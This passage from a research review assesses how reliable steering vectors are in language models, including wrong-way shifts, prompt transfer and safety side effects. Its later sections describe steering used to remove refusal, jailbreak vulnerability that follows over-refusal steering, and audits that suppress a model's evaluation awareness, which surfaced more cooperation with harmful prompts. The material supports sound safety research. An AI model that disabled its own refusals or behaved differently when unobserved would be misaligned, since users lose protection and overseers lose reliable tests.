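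In 2024, Tan and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. They measured steerability as a slope for each question in 40 datasets, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Most slopes for corrigibility were close to a high median, but those for the preference for immediate rewards formed two separate clusters, so their median described few of the questions well.

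The answer letter explained part of the variation. Corrigibility was easier to steer when the target answer was B, while a dataset about the model's self-awareness was easier to steer when it was A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering toward "Yes" was usually easier. These differences appeared even though the training examples were balanced. Correcting for a model's general tendency to choose A doesn't remove them, because it shifts the score equally at every steering strength and leaves the slope unchanged. The letter and the yes-or-no wording explained much of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

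*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, comparing the preference score at strength 1 with the score at strength 0. The score moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably move about half of the scores the wrong way, so a share near 50% is no evidence that the vector captured the behaviour.

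Steering can move a prediction the wrong way without making the answer wrong. If the target answer's lead falls from 3 to 2.8, the model still chooses it. The count of wrong-way changes also treats a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 2. It is therefore better evidence about the vector's direction than about how many answers steering would make wrong.

### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either as the system prompt or before the user's question. In two of their four tests, they took the vector from ordinary prompts and tested it on prompts whose user message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they took the vector from prompts whose system message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and tested it on prompts whose user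 message did the opposite.

They compared each transferred vector with one built for the new prompts:

relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with a vector built for the new prompts

If the two slopes are 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the transferred vector keeps 62.5% of the effect.

Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were generally also easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, steering was weaker with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

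Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. This relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability. It still suggests a practical problem, because developers often want to steer a model toward something it wouldn't normally do.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models answered the same questions in the same format, so a badly written dataset would make a behaviour look hard to steer in both. Testing with new questions about the same behaviours could separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the questions.

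### Agreement between training differences

If the activation differences in the training pairs point in similar directions, their average represents each of them well. Like Bhattarai and Alhanai, Braun and colleagues measured this agreement by the average cosine between the differences and the steering vector. In datasets with higher agreement, steering had larger effects and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

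A second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction:

d' = (gap between the two means) / √(average of the two variances)

Dividing by the spread matters because two groups can overlap heavily even when the gap between them is large. A behaviour with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups has a d' of 4, while one with a gap of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 has a d' of only 1. The signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used also accounts for the spread, and it too predicted steerability.

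The extended analysis in Braun's thesis suggests that vector length explains part of the result. For example, the pair differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have length 1.41, but their average, (1, 0), has length 1 because the second coordinates cancel. Braun reports that the ratio of difference length to vector length is near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones. If all differences have about the same length, this ratio is one divided by their average cosine with the vector, which implies average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

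Low agreement therefore produces a shorter vector, which gives a smaller push at strength 1. This could explain some of the smaller effects, but it less easily explains the wrong-way changes. As long as the score responds roughly in proportion to the push, shortening a vector shrinks a change without reversing it. The link between agreement and wrong-way changes is therefore stronger evidence that direction matters than the link between agreement and smaller effects.

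Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type was clearly better than the others. Steering shifted the model's predictions opposite to the intended direction on 29% to 43% of questions.

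Prompts with instructions or examples made the training differences agree much more. With some of them, ten pairs were enough to give nearly the same vector as 500. Steering didn't become more reliable, perhaps because the differences agreed on the effect of the added instruction, which was the same in every pair, and not on the behaviour itself. Agreement may therefore help a developer rank behaviours when all the vectors come from the same kind of prompt, but a developer shouldn't choose a prompt type because it produces high agreement. (The test questions resembled the original training prompts, which may have put the other types at a disadvantage.)

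### Fifty behaviours in generated text

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such link between separation and success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, and imitations of pirates and public figures, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100. Separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.045 with the rating for the target behaviour. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong linear relationship is unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

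The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Output | One answer token | Generated text |
| Predictor | Cosine, or gap divided by spread | Gap without division by spread |
| Measure of success | Change from the unsteered score | Rating of the steered answer |
| Steering strength | 1 | A search from 1 to 20 |

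It is unclear whether Bas and Novak measured separation in the activations. They first describe separation as the average activation difference, but their account of the statistics refers to a difference in "trait expression", which would be a difference between ratings of the training examples. The two are not interchangeable, because a model could write two very different answers while its activations at the chosen layer barely separate.

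Their measure of success also counts how strongly the model shows the attribute without steering. If steering raises a friendliness rating from 85 to 90 and a pirate rating from 5 to 65, friendliness gets the higher score even though the pirate rating rose much more. Braun and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the unsteered score.

Steering strength could also obscure a relationship. Bas and Novak found that the trait rating rises with strength at first, then falls at high strengths, where the text becomes incoherent. A longer vector reaches the peak and the decline at lower strengths. Length could therefore help some behaviours and hurt others, leaving little correlation overall.

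They conclude that steering suits dispositions better than knowledge. Steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but only 51.4 for public figures, where prompting averaged 89.1. The explanation is plausible, since a vector for Marie Curie would have to supply facts about her life as well as a manner of speaking. However, all the vectors acted at layer 15, and another layer might have suited public figures better. The ranking of categories also varied within the study. Personas such as pirates had higher peak ratings than personality traits in the search over steering strengths, but scored only 67.1 in the comparison with prompting.

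A third predictor, how well a concept lines up with the model's linear readout, did well on 24 pairs of opposing concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes concepts that line up in this way from those that only a nonlinear classifier can detect in the activations. Steering with a difference of means worked on the aligned concepts and failed on the others. Alignment measured in a Gemma model correlated with steering success in a Qwen model (0.85) and a Llama model (0.88). Success meant a change in output probabilities, so this result, like that of Braun and colleagues, doesn't show whether geometry predicts success in long answers. Rating generated text for the 36 multiple-choice behaviours, with d' and agreement computed from the same vectors, would test this directly.

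### Whether the extraction method is to blame

If one vector fails to change a behaviour, another may succeed. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) argue this in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, using 512 concepts that range from fears and moods to expertise in academic fields. To build a vector for fear of marriage, they asked the model what it thought of each of 400 short statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage.

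Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which open the model's turn, and earlier work read the activation at one fixed token. The choice of token turned out to matter a great deal. These are the shares of concepts that Llama 3.1 8B expressed successfully, in percent:

| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
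| Word "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

The last row uses whichever of the four tokens attends most to the instruction, chosen separately in each layer. It succeeded on 78.2% of concepts, compared with 49.3% for the earlier method, which used the closing marker. Testing all four tokens and keeping the best one for each kind of concept would have reached 73.5%, so most of the gain comes from avoiding a bad token. The attention rule does this without generating and scoring answers for each token.

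A second change, to the training labels, raised success to about 95%. Ordinary labels assign a 1 to every prompt with the instruction, treating them all as equally good examples. But an instruction to be afraid of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. They then trained a predictor of this amount and took the direction along which its output changes most.

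The 95% success rate is probably higher than a user would get in everyday use, because each concept is scored on its best output over several steering strengths, whereas a developer usually has to fix one strength in advance. If each of five strengths had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. The earlier method was scored the same way, so the improvement over it is real.

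The experiment shows that some concepts only looked unsteerable because of how researchers had built the vector. AxBench supports this, since trained vectors scored much higher there than differences of means. But Davarmanesh and colleagues counted steerable concepts and did not measure the share of inputs that move the wrong way, which Braun found stayed high when the training prompts changed. Training a vector directly on the 36 multiple-choice datasets would help show whether this problem also comes from how the vector is built. If many new questions still moved the wrong way despite plenty of training data, the more likely cause would be adding the same vector to every input.

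### What a steering test should measure

Pres and colleagues set four requirements for a steering test:

- It should use open-ended prompts like those the model will meet in use.
- It should measure the model's probabilities as well as the text it happens to produce.
- It should allow comparisons between behaviours.
- It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

Their own test has 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. It measures how steering changes the likelihood of each continuation, focusing on cases where the unsteered model is furthest from the wanted preference. The results below use a rescaled log-likelihood and cover the hardest 25% of continuations for Llama 2 7B Chat. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the output of selected attention heads.

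| Method and goal | Rise for wanted continuations | Fall for unwanted continuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ITI, more truthful | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more corrigible | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more short-sighted | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The last two vectors only made the unwanted continuations less likely. This might be enough to reduce toxicity, but not to make a model express a new trait. The test only partly meets its first requirement, because GPT-4 wrote the continuations and Llama might rarely write anything like them, with or without steering.

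Later benchmarks meet most of these requirements. AxBench and SteerScope rate generated text on one scale across hundreds of concepts and include prompting as a baseline. They also give every method the same data, which makes results easier to compare than when each paper uses its own test set. SteerScope also checks broadly whether the steered model has lost other abilities. Neither benchmark reports how likely the steered model was to produce an answer with the target concept, so one sampled answer per question can hide that the model would fail about half the time. Both use single requests, so they don't test whether steering keeps working over a long conversation or while a model uses tools.

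### Changes in other safety behaviours

A steering vector can work on new inputs and still change behaviours it was not meant to change. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects with 18 datasets on nine aspects of safety, including bias, hallucination, sycophancy and moral judgement. They tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tried to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. They also tried to remove the models' refusal of harmful requests, to measure how easily an attacker could disable that safeguard.

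With y for the score before steering and y' for the score after it, both between 0 and 1, the two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y' − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √( average of (y' − y)² over the other datasets )

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 counts as 0.25, as does a rise from 0.90 to 0.925. Entanglement measures the size of the changes on other datasets and ignores their direction, so an improvement in honesty adds as much as an equal loss. Squaring the changes gives large ones extra weight. If one of four datasets changes by 0.2 and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 0.1, but if all four change by 0.05, it is 0.05.

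Steering worked best for removing refusal, where the two strongest methods achieved more than half of the possible change on Llama and Qwen. Results for hallucination were weaker and less consistent. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable to side effects, with losses of up to 76%. Removing refusal also lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views as far as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

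These are the largest changes among many combinations of model, method, target and dataset, so a typical side effect is smaller. They still matter to developers because a side effect's direction in one model didn't predict its direction in another. A developer who has checked how a hallucination vector affects political views in Llama would have to check again before using the same method on Qwen.

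A test of the right behaviour can still miss damage if its inputs are too easy. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* examines steering methods meant to reduce over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. All the methods reduced it, and the models kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests. But they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. A safety test that used only openly harmful requests would have missed this.

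### Steering inside a developer's audits

Braun, Tan et al., Bas and Novak, Davarmanesh et al., and Siu et al. all steered open models from 2023 or 2024 with at most 70 billion parameters. The success rates and side effects they reported may not apply to current frontier models.

Developers also steer their own models to test them. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, a LessWrong post, quotes a report from a developer that suppressed its model's internal representations of being evaluated to learn how the model might act when it doesn't suspect a test. In automated audits, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse.

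Such an audit depends on the intervention having few side effects. If suppressing evaluation awareness also weakened refusal, the model would cooperate with more harmful requests even if it had never behaved better when observed. Steering with random vectors of the same length can show how much any disturbance of that size changes behaviour, but it can't rule out that the evaluation-awareness vector overlaps with refusal. The post also suggests that a model might notice the steering and change its behaviour in response. Its author doesn't claim that this has compromised any evaluation so far, but expects the risk to grow as models become more capable.
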